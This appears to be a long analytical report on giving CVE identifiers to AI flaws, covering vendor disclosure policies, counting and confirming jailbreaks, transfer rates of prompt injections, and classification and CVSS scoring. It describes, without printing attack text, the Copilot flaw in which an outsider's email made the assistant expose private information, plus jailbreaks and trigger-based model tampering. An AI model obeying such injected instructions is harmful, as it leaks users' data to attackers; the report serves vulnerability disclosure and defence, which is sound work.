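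That answer does not help when the weights contain the private information. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a model trained on a clinic's files, this could reveal who was a patient there. NVIDIA would have the surrounding system prevent such attacks by monitoring queries, or by using differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the results. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can query them without being monitored. Developers usually apply differential privacy during training, so adding it usually means training a new model. In this case, the model seems like the right thing to give an identifier.

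### The case for a wider list

Other researchers want common names for more than security problems. Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw also covers violations of safety policies, so the jailbroken model has a flaw whether its developer calls the ban on poison recipes a security policy or a safety policy.

Longpre and colleagues, citing Cattell and colleagues, write that MITRE recognises some CVEs in machine learning but that the existing disclosure system has no precedent for many other cases.

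Suppose a medical chatbot regularly confuses two drugs with similar names, and hospitals in Chengdu and Zagreb each write their own description of the fault. Without a shared identifier, it is hard to tell that both descriptions refer to the same fault. Mann and Christey had this problem with software vulnerabilities in the 1990s, although no attacker is involved here. Security researchers have similar trouble with attacks that have no identifier. Zafran, a security company, argues that detections are harder to write and repairs are harder to plan when each researcher describes a form of data poisoning differently.

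Deciding which AI problems should get an identifier is difficult because the meaning of "undesirable effects" varies between countries, whereas confidentiality, integrity and availability mean roughly the same thing in most of them. One government may require a chatbot to avoid a political subject, while users elsewhere would report that avoidance as a flaw.

A wider list would also need a different kind of evidence. A CNA can often confirm a software vulnerability by reproducing it once. It would have to ask a chatbot many questions and count the errors to confirm that the chatbot regularly confuses two drugs. Preferring easy, repeatable failures, as Cattell and Ghosh do, would remove many trivial reports, but somebody would still have to run the tests, and many CNAs were already overloaded in 2026.

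The drug error still needs a common name, but these objections are good reasons to doubt that CVE is the right body to assign it.

### The unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has been working for more than two years on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get CVE IDs. Its AI working group formed in August 2024, according to Zafran. In January 2025, the group was drafting a document to clarify the matter, according to the CVE Program's minutes. Board members wanted to publish a blog post and collect comments early, so that formal guidance would not surprise people.

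By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. According to the CVE Program's minutes, its subjects included prompt injection and a type of bug in which opening a model file runs code hidden inside it. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The Board discussed whether to release the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and saw a need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

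The program does not appear to have published the playbook since then. The rules that took effect in August 2026 could have included its advice, but they contain nothing on AI beyond rule 4.2.3. For now, each company decides for itself which AI problems get an identifier.

### What the companies do

OpenAI has the most explicit policy. Since November 2025, its CVE assignments have excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other problems with a model's behaviour or content. It asks people to report these through separate safety channels. OpenAI assigns CVE IDs only to exploitable flaws that it considers important, and generally does not reserve them for flaws on its own servers.

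Rule 4.2.3 applies to cloud services as well as AI, so a CNA could not refuse an ID solely because a flaw was on a server. The word "generally" in OpenAI's policy leaves room for exceptions, and OpenAI could give another reason for refusing, such as that customers have nothing to install. But the CVE Program recommends publishing a vulnerability that could cause significant harm and assigning it an ID, even if nobody other than the provider has to act. OpenAI's policy also sets a stricter threshold than the CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies. Under the pilot, any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the program's criteria should get an ID, whatever its severity.

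Microsoft has assigned identifiers to flaws in a hosted AI product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider's email could manipulate Copilot into exposing information it should have protected. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything.

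Microsoft still assigned it an ID, CVE-2025-32711. The copy of the record at GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft, as the CNA, reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June. The record has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which CNAs must use when every known affected product exists only as a hosted service. Microsoft also published *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory for another Copilot flaw that required no action from customers.

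An ID can be useful even when users have no patch to install. A hospital that used Copilot before the fix may want to check whether an attacker obtained patient records. Its security staff, its lawyers and Microsoft can use the ID to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. However, Microsoft and its subsidiaries do not assign IDs consistently. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid Aonan Guan for reporting a prompt injection flaw in a coding agent but assigned no CVE ID.

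Google also assigns CVE identifiers to some flaws in hosted services. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud decided to do this for critical flaws even when customers don't need to act. One example in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* is CVE-2026-14934, a missing permission check that could have let one customer take over another's repositories. This was a conventional software flaw, so it doesn't show how Google would treat a jailbreak.

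Google's reward programme for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained that people should report content-based safety concerns through the feedback function inside each product, which records the model version and user context that Google's safety teams need for diagnosis. This is a sensible way to collect details for a repair, but it doesn't give anyone outside Google a name for the problem.

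Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their responses. Its bug bounty policy, published in May 2026, also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for them. The bug bounty policy does not treat every risky action by an agent as a vulnerability. For example, users of the coding agent Claude Code can turn on a mode that lets it edit files without asking. Other software may then run the edited files, which Anthropic considers the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. The CVE rules similarly advise against treating an authorised user's well-documented change to the default settings as a vulnerability.

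The Google and Anthropic policies cover only reports and rewards, so neither company has ruled out a CVE ID for a jailbreak. Anthropic's scope as a CNA includes its services as well as its software, as Callahan reports, so the company could assign CVE IDs to flaws in its hosted products. But a report sent to a safety mailbox or through a feedback button is unlikely to reach the staff who assign CVE IDs.

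### How many AI problems have a CVE ID

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. Several AI agents sorted them into three groups, with some proposing classifications and others criticising them. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain: conventional vulnerabilities in software that AI products rely on | 1.05% | 1,340 |
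| Adversarial AI: attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-relevant CVEs | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Small classification errors could greatly change the numbers for adversarial AI. If the agents wrongly put one in every 200 other records into that group, they would add about 640 false cases, nearly as many as the whole group contains. They could also miss real cases because many CVE descriptions are short. The abstract gives no error rate. Maugeri recommends that future studies use more capable models and read the full advisories behind the records. His finding that AI-relevant CVEs are a small minority would hold even with fairly large errors, but the 0.52% figure is only a rough estimate.

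Even a perfect classifier could count only the problems to which CNAs had assigned CVE identifiers. If CNAs leave out jailbreaks, jailbreaks will be rare in the CVE list however common they are in practice. The same caution applies to the finding that two-thirds of AI-relevant CVEs are conventional. It fits the working group's view that most issues arise in applications, but it could also reflect the choices of CNAs that share this view.

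*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE ID, so people who search only by CVE ID will miss nearly all of these discussions. The figure doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities without an ID, because several discussions can concern one vulnerability and others may be questions or general advice.

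### Five problems, sorted

This table applies the CVE rules and the companies' practice to five problems. "In" means that a CNA should recognise the problem as a vulnerability, although a company such as OpenAI might still not give it an identifier if it is on a server.

| Problem | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A framework runs hidden code when a user opens a model file | In | An attacker can take control of the user's computer, and the mistake is in conventional software |
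| An outsider's email makes an office assistant reveal private documents | In | The assistant fails to keep information confidential, and Microsoft has numbered such a flaw |
| A medical chatbot regularly gives wrong doses in answer to ordinary questions | Out | There is no attacker and no effect on security |
| Somebody tampers with a model so that it misbehaves on a hidden trigger | Disputed | A CNA may count it, but NVIDIA would often prefer other ways of tracking it |
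| One paragraph of text makes a model answer almost any forbidden request | Disputed | CNAs can disagree on whether the ban is a security policy and whether the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective |

Whether an AI problem qualifies for a CVE identifier is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The chatbot that gives wrong doses could injure more people than the office assistant that leaks data, but it is the clearest example of a problem that should be left out of CVE.

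### Widen CVE, build another list, or link the two

The CVE Program could widen its list without starting again. It must consider updating its rules if a consensus develops about a "vulnerability-like" issue. The rules already let CNAs recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. One example in the rules is software that sends data unencrypted, which people once accepted and now often regard as a vulnerability.

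The rule on physical attacks could be a model for jailbreaks. CNAs normally do not count physical attacks as vulnerabilities, but they can if a product has a specific security feature, claim or policy against them. The program could assign a CVE ID to a jailbreak that defeats a specific public claim, such as a developer's statement that its model will not give instructions for making nerve agents. CNAs could then check the jailbreak against that claim. However, a developer could avoid CVE IDs by making fewer or weaker claims.

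Widening CVE further to include wrong doses would be much harder. The program would have to change its definition of a vulnerability, and hospitals' scanners would receive entries that security staff cannot fix.

A separate list could set its own definition. The existing attempt is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Contributors submit problems, each of which gets a unique ID and a short description, and AVID has its own system for classifying them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and noted that AVID does not currently cover problems in deployment or operation. That is a serious limitation, since the hospitals found the drug error while using the chatbot. Maugeri's figures are uncertain, but CVE probably has many more entries on attacks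 against AI than AVID has on all subjects.

AVID's small size suggests that a list needs more than a good definition to be useful. CVE already has a large network of CNAs, and security tools around the world read its records. A separate list would have to build a similar network. It would also create duplicates. For example, the Copilot leak could have an entry in both lists, and somebody would have to match the two.

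Linking the lists is the most practical choice. CVE would keep its security test, and the other list would take any AI flaw that enough people need to discuss. The CVE Program already lets CNAs put other organisations' identifiers in a record's references, so this would not require a new definition of a vulnerability. The researcher's jailbreak could get a number on the wider list immediately. If a CNA later decided it was a vulnerability, the CNA could assign a CVE ID, and the two entries could cite each other.

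The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has become a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and its CSAI Foundation is organising work with other CNAs on flaws in AI agents and problems that CVE doesn't cover. SecurityBrief reports that the alliance can initially assign CVE IDs only to vulnerabilities in its own software tools, so it cannot yet assign one to a jailbreak or a poisoned model. A linked system would still need an organisation with the staff and money to keep the wider list current.

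## Telling one AI flaw from another

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that accepts a jailbreak as a vulnerability must still decide how many vulnerabilities there are, which products have them, and whether a repair has worked. For ordinary software, engineers can usually answer these questions by pointing to faulty code, a version number and a test that gives the same result every time, but AI models often lack all three.

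### One, three or five identifiers

A researcher finds one paragraph of text that bypasses the safeguards of five models from three companies. Company B made its two models by fine-tuning (training an existing "base" model further for a particular use).

| Company | Models | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two hosted models | One filter screens requests to both |
| B | Two downloadable models | Both come from the same base model |
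| C | One hosted model | Not applicable |

The CVE Program's counting rules can support one, three or five CVE IDs for this jailbreak.

A CNA assigns five CVE IDs if it treats each model as a separate product with its own weights and concludes that the models share no code. It also assigns five if it is unsure, which is likely because the rules were written for software and it is unclear whether weights count as code.

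A CNA assigns three IDs if it counts what each company has to repair. Company A's two models share one ID because a single filter update protects both. Company B's two models also share one if the flaw comes from their base model, since they then arguably share the vulnerable code. Company C's model gets the third. If Company B had to retrain its two models separately, the CNA would assign four.

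A CNA assigns one ID if it cannot tell whether the five problems can be fixed independently. The rule on functionality that nobody can use securely would also give one ID, but it fits poorly here because it concerns a product that uses another product's functionality, and the three companies built their models separately.

A CNA therefore assigns one ID if it is unsure about repairs, but five if it is unsure about shared code. A careful CNA could be unsure about both for the same jailbreak.

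The number of IDs may depend on who assigns them. If all three companies are CNAs for their own products, each has the right of first refusal for its own models, and none can assign IDs for the others' models. That makes at least three IDs likely unless the companies cooperate, as the rules recommend when a flaw falls within several CNAs' scopes.

Five separate IDs are most useful to a defender. A hospital in Zagreb that runs one of Company B's models wants to know whether that model is safe, and Company A might have fixed its own models months earlier. One record can list five products with a separate status for each, but this works only if CNAs fill in the "affected" field correctly. Participants at a 2025 workshop called that field perhaps the most critical and most misunderstood, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025).

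A single ID is better for a researcher who studies the method, because every paper and test result about it would then have the same label, but three IDs let the companies close one for each repair.

The best compromise is probably to number the repairs and link the records. CNAs are already supposed to explain how CVE IDs are related when this is useful. The three records could all cite the method's entry in a wider list of AI flaws.

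### How often models share a flaw

Giving a jailbreak a single ID would make more sense if jailbreaks that worked on one model usually worked on the rest. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report very different rates of transfer between models.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from a public competition with 464 participants. They reran 2,679 successful prompt injections on the 13 models in the competition and two others. In the test, the attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the least robust.

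Attacks transferred much more often in some directions than in others. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, so these rates may overstate how often attacks transfer without adaptation. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern. Injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1.

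*APort Vault* (2026) found much less transfer when success meant making an AI agent complete an unauthorized payment. At the middle levels of difficulty, researchers replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models. Only 83 beat any model, 43 of those beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. Attacks that got an agent to request a payment transferred far more readily than attacks that got the payment through. Two testers who define success differently could therefore disagree about whether models share a flaw.

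A CNA can't safely assume that the other models are affected or unaffected. The CVE rules let it mark a product's status "unknown" and recommend finding out within a reasonable time whether the product is affected. If a jailbreak works on an especially robust model, developers of weaker models have good reason to test it on their own models quickly.

Small changes in wording create another counting problem. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks from one participant that differed only slightly from each other. Together they worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 test scenarios. If every text got its own ID, one person could fill a list with variants of the same attack. A jailbreak ID should therefore cover a recognisable pattern, with the exact texts as examples.

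### What models have in common

Programmers can compare two products' code to see whether both contain the same faulty library. Nobody can yet find a jailbreak in a model's weights this way, so researchers compare how models behave.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small base models, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of training data. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They called a prompt reliable if it got past a model's safeguards at least nine times in ten.

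| What the second model shares with the first | Chance that a reliable prompt is also reliable on it |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 75.0% |
| The same training data, but a different training run | 60.9% |
| Neither | 58.7% |

Most of the drop came from changing the training run, and also changing the data made little difference. If CNAs want an equivalent of "shared code" for models, a shared base model is therefore a better choice than shared data. The 75.0% figure probably understates the similarity between models with the same base, because Chang and colleagues took only 20 answers per prompt. With so few answers, a prompt near the nine-in-ten threshold could pass on one model and fail on the other by chance.

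The models had about a billion weights each, far fewer than leading commercial models, and all had the same kind of safety training. The results are therefore a weak guide to what happens when two companies fine-tune one base model for different purposes. However, *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak vulnerabilities from their base models.

Whether two models share a flaw is also a matter of degree. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 downloadable models and found that the more similarly two models represent text internally, the more they tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. There was no obvious cutoff for counting two models as sharing a flaw, so a CNA would have to choose one.

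### Naming the affected model

A product name may not be enough to identify a model. The US agency NIST reported that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had to distinguish an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from an earlier model with the same name when comparing results.

One product can also use two models. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of the tasks in one set of tests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A report that names only Fable 5 could therefore describe an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic had a similar problem when it examined a researcher's claimed bypass of Fable 5 and concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs, SecurityWeek reports.

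The same model can be far more vulnerable in one setting than in another. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Listing Opus 4.6 only as "affected" would needlessly alarm the coding tool's users, while listing it as "not affected" would mislead everyone else.

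Reports therefore need to include the access route, as developers requested when they spoke to Longpre and colleagues. A broad label is still useful for sending out warnings. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) suggest that Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3". But a hospital in Chengdu could not tell from that tag whether its own fine-tuned copy of Llama has the flaw.

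Three kinds of identifier could make the name more precise.

A package URL is a standard way to write where a software package comes from, and it can point to a model's page on a public site such as Hugging Face. The CVE Program decided in 2025 to allow package URLs in its records, but they are optional and cannot include a version, which belongs in a separate field. They work best for open-source software. A hosted model usually has no public package, so its record would more likely use Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), an older naming scheme better suited to commercial products. CPE still needs a version number or another way to tell releases apart.

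A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If two people's weights files have the same hash, they almost certainly have the same model. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so a compressed or fine-tuned copy of a model can have the same flaw and a different hash. Customers of a hosted model cannot calculate a hash because they never receive the file.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats, can describe AI models and their training data as well as software. If Company B's customers had such lists, they could search them for the base model and find products built on it, though a supplier may leave components out. Even a complete list shows only where a flaw might have spread. A full training recipe does not identify a model either. When Chang and colleagues repeated one training run with the same data, order and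 starting weights, the new model's weak points resembled the original's only slightly more than those of a model from an unrelated run did.

Behaviour may offer a fourth option for hosted models. Chang and colleagues matched models to their base models, from among 75 candidates, 98% of the time using responses to just 50 jailbreak prompts. Outsiders might use a similar test to detect when a provider has replaced the model behind a service. It is too early to rely on this method, because it has worked only on small models with the same safety training.

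Until better identifiers exist, dates can help identify which AI system had a flaw. The CVE rules let a record identify an affected product by date as well as by version. "Company C's chatbot on 3 November 2026" is imprecise if the company was testing two versions that day, but the company can look up what it was running.

### Proving that a flaw exists

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

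In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four downloadable models, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got different results across the 20 runs, such as a refusal in one and a partial answer in another. Between 5% and 12% changed even at temperature zero, which should remove the deliberate randomness. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single test agreed with the overall result 92.5% of the time. Larsen used no jailbreaks, so the rates may differ for requests that include one.

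Reported attacks also often work only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A company that tries a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal therefore has little reason to reject the report.

The AI model that researchers often use to judge whether an answer is harmful can also be wrong. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten. This lowered measured success by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with accepting a single verdict. The difference disappeared when the judge always gave the same verdict on the same answer. The test set was small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the judge clearly caused it.

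A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Using an automated judge, Chang and colleagues estimated that models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average. They lowered the estimate to 27.8% after people checked a sample of the judge's labels.

### Proving that a flaw is fixed

Suppose Company C changes its model and retests the jailbreak 100 times without a single success. The true success rate could still be about 3%.

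If the true success rate is *p*, one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and 100 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^100. At a rate of 3%, this is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A result with a 5% chance is unusual but quite possible, and statisticians commonly use 5% as the cut-off. In general, *n* failures in a row are consistent with a true rate of up to approximately 3/*n*.

By the same calculation, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, since all 100 fail only about 5% of the time. Company C's system could therefore have a flaw that almost anyone could exploit in an afternoon, even though its test was clean.

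| Retests, all failed | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the attacker's chance at 5%, the company needs about 58 retests in which the attack fails for every attempt the attacker might make. That is practical for a short prompt and an automated judge, but much less so for an agent that takes an hour per task.

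Comparing results before and after a repair can also make the repair seem to help when it had no effect. Suppose the jailbreak worked twice in 100 attempts before the repair and never in 100 attempts afterwards. If the repair had no effect and the two successes fell at random among the 200 attempts, both would fall in the first 100 about a quarter of the time.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. In Anthropic's graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had that chance independently, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual rate was 78.6%. Some cases must have been much harder than others. Similarly, repeated attempts in a US government test raised the average success rate of agent hijacking from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company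 that makes tools for AI developers.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own success probability. An average success rate of 3% could mean that every request succeeds 3% of the time, so an attacker with 100 tries at any one of them will probably succeed. It could also mean that three requests in 100 always succeed and the other 97 never do, so retrying makes no difference.

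Retesting the original text also doesn't show whether a repair stops new variants. CAISI found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at resisting older hijacking attacks, but attacks designed for the new model succeeded far more often. If a reworded jailbreak gets through after a repair, the CVE rules let a CNA treat it as a new vulnerability or keep the existing ID. Keeping the ID seems better when the pattern is the same, because a new ID would suggest that the first repair had worked.

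### What a record should state

"Affected" and "fixed" are too vague for a flaw that appears at random. A record should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and work out what the result rules out. This example describes a test of one of Company B's models:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Company B's smaller model, with the hash of its weights file and the name of its base model |
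| Access route | Downloaded and run locally, with no filter |
| Date | 3 November 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, with no instructions from an operator |
| Attempts | 20 forbidden requests, 50 attempts each |
| Successes | 31 out of 1,000, all from two of the requests |
| Judge | An automated judge, with a person checking every success |

The overall success rate is 3.1%, but for the two vulnerable requests it is 31%. At that rate, someone who tries either of them ten times has about a 98% chance of success. If Company B tests a repair by repeating all 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, only 100 of them will have tested the two vulnerable requests, so a success rate of about 3% on those two would still be plausible.

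## Classifying AI flaws and rating their severity

A hospital that learns of an AI flaw needs to know what type of flaw it is and how urgently to act. For ordinary software, its staff would look up the type in CWE and the severity on the CVSS scale. For AI flaws, there are at least six classification schemes and several competing severity scales, and the same flaw can get a quite different label or rating depending on which is used.

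### What each scheme sorts by

CWE classifies weaknesses by root cause, the mistake a developer could correct. Several of its entries concern generative AI. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside material in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish it from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426 covers products that do not properly check a model's output before using it. CWE-1434, added in September 2025, covers products that run a model with insecure settings, such as an unsuitable temperature.

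MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks by what the attacker does. Its "tactics" are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting data out, and its "techniques" are ways of achieving them. It lists prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate techniques.

NIST's 2025 revision of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies them by type and by the attacker's goal. For generative AI, that goal can be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private information, or get it to help with something forbidden.

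OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that prompt injection came first in both the 2023 and 2025 lists, and that OWASP counts jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. A report labelled "prompt injection" can therefore mean different things to users of OWASP's list and users of ATLAS.

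AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, classifies each problem under two views, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Auditors use the effect view, which has three domains: security, ethics and performance. Developers use the life-cycle view, which has six stages, from understanding the business need to deployment. One AVID report from 2025 describes a sentiment classification model that gave biased results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", with India and Iraq among the examples. AVID filed this under ethics (bias and group fairness) in the effect view and under deployment in the life-cycle view.

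The OECD sorts by harm, whatever the technical cause.

### One flaw under six schemes

The table applies these schemes to the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in which an outsider's email could make the assistant expose private information.

| Scheme | Closest label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427, or CWE-1426 | What the attacker gains |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration | The developer's mistake |
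| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, with privacy compromise as the goal | The developer's mistake |
| OWASP 2025 | Prompt injection, and sensitive information disclosure | Whether the instructions came from the user or from an outsider |
| AVID | Security: information leak, at deployment | The hidden instructions |
| OECD | A hazard that could breach legally protected rights | How the attack works |

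The ATLAS and NIST labels match well here, so software could translate one into the other. Translating the NIST label into OWASP's loses the word "indirect", and nobody can recover it from OWASP's label alone.

The Copilot flaw is harder to match to an AVID category because AVID's security categories do not include prompt injection. One person might file it as an information leak, which AVID groups under over-permissive interfaces, while another might file it as an "adversarial example", which AVID groups under ways to bypass a model. Both choices are reasonable, but someone searching one category would miss reports filed under the other.

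The two CWE entries in the table suggest different fixes. CWE-1427 suggests that Microsoft should have kept the email's text separate from its own instructions, and CWE-1426 suggests that it should have checked Copilot's answer before the answer could leak data. Either fix might have stopped the attack, so a CNA could justify using both entries.

The OECD label is the least useful for fixing the flaw. A Copilot server that required no login would get the same label, although the two flaws have nothing else in common.

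A conversion table between schemes can't add information that the original label lacked, so a record should store the cause and the attack method in separate fields. It could have a third field for harm, but people often leave optional fields empty, and two fields that every CNA fills in would be more useful than six that most CNAs skip. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lets its editors label each incident under several taxonomies, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* found that most reports contain only basic details such as the title, date and system.

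### Attempts at a single taxonomy

Another approach is to merge the schemes, as Piao, Li and Woods (2025) did in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* to build a "meta-taxonomy" for their study of 264 companies. They searched computer security conferences, found 146 papers, and drew 13 taxonomies from them. They condensed these into six categories of AI vulnerability, then used 260 papers on AI security and safety from 2020 to 2024 to check whether the categories were complete.

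The method suits a list of attacks better than a list of all AI flaws. Piao and colleagues kept papers on offensive security and left out those on detection, defence and usability. They classified 1,130 real incidents with a different taxonomy, from MIT, which also covers problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Most of the incidents they matched to vendors concerned the safety of a system's content, whereas researchers and vendors had concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Categories from the research literature may therefore be least detailed for the most common kinds of incident.

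The taxonomy from MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is much narrower. It covers only single-prompt attacks, sorts them by how they manipulate the model, and gives each exactly one label. Two testers counting the same attacks should therefore reach the same totals. But the taxonomy excludes methods such as Crescendo, in which the attacker starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates, and it gives only one label to a prompt that combines two tricks.

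### Scoring the Copilot flaw with CVSS

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* divides the inputs to a CVSS score into four groups. Base inputs describe the vulnerability's lasting qualities, Threat inputs describe what changes over time, Environmental inputs describe one user's circumstances, and Supplemental inputs provide extra information. If nobody fills in the Threat and Environmental inputs, the score defaults to the worst case for both.

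Many records still use version 3.1, whose base score is simple enough to work out by hand. For each input, the scorer picks a description, which has a fixed number. For the Copilot flaw, suppose the attacker works over a network (0.85), meets no special obstacles (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and needs nothing from the victim (0.85). A serious loss of confidentiality counts for 0.56.

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

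Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

The sum is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, a "high" severity rating. But several of these choices are debatable for an AI assistant, and the score depends heavily on them.

| Judgement | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.5 | High |
| The victim must first ask the assistant a question | 6.5 | Medium |
| The attack often fails, so it counts as complex | 5.9 | Medium |
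| Both of these | 5.3 | Medium |
| The documents belong to a separate system from the assistant | 8.6 | High |
| They do, and the attacker can also alter the assistant's answers | 9.3 | Critical |

Microsoft published a score of 9.3 for the real flaw. A scorer who made the most lenient choices in the table would have scored it four points lower.

### Inputs that CVSS doesn't define for AI

The clearest gap in CVSS is that it doesn't record how often an attack succeeds. Under version 3.1, an attack has low complexity if the attacker can expect "repeatable success". A prompt injection that usually fails can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying, so a scorer could justify rating its complexity as low or high. Version 4.0 adds a separate metric for attacks that may need several launches, but the metric has only two values, so an attack that works half the time can get the same value as one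 that works once in a thousand tries.

CVSS base scores also leave out much of what a model can do once someone misuses it. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The Environmental inputs can capture some of this difference, but each organisation has to fill them in, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

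The most serious omission is harm outside the attacked system. Suppose a jailbreak makes a model explain how to produce a poison. The system leaks no data, nobody alters it, and it keeps running, so all three impact inputs are "none" and the base score is zero, however dangerous the recipe. Version 4.0 lets a scorer add a note about human safety in the Supplemental group, but the note doesn't change the score.

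People also disagree when they score ordinary software flaws. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored even widespread types of vulnerability inconsistently. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities they had already scored. AI flaws are unlikely to be scored more consistently, because the inputs are vaguer.

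A consistent score can still be a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing vulnerabilities by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA has stopped basing US federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS. The agencies now use a decision tree called SSVC, which also accounts for whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability and whether they can automate the attack.

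### Adapting severity ratings to AI

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems uses words instead of a formula. A prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to "important". These criteria are easy to apply to the Copilot flaw and avoid most of the choices in the CVSS table. However, the "important" label doesn't show how often an attack works.

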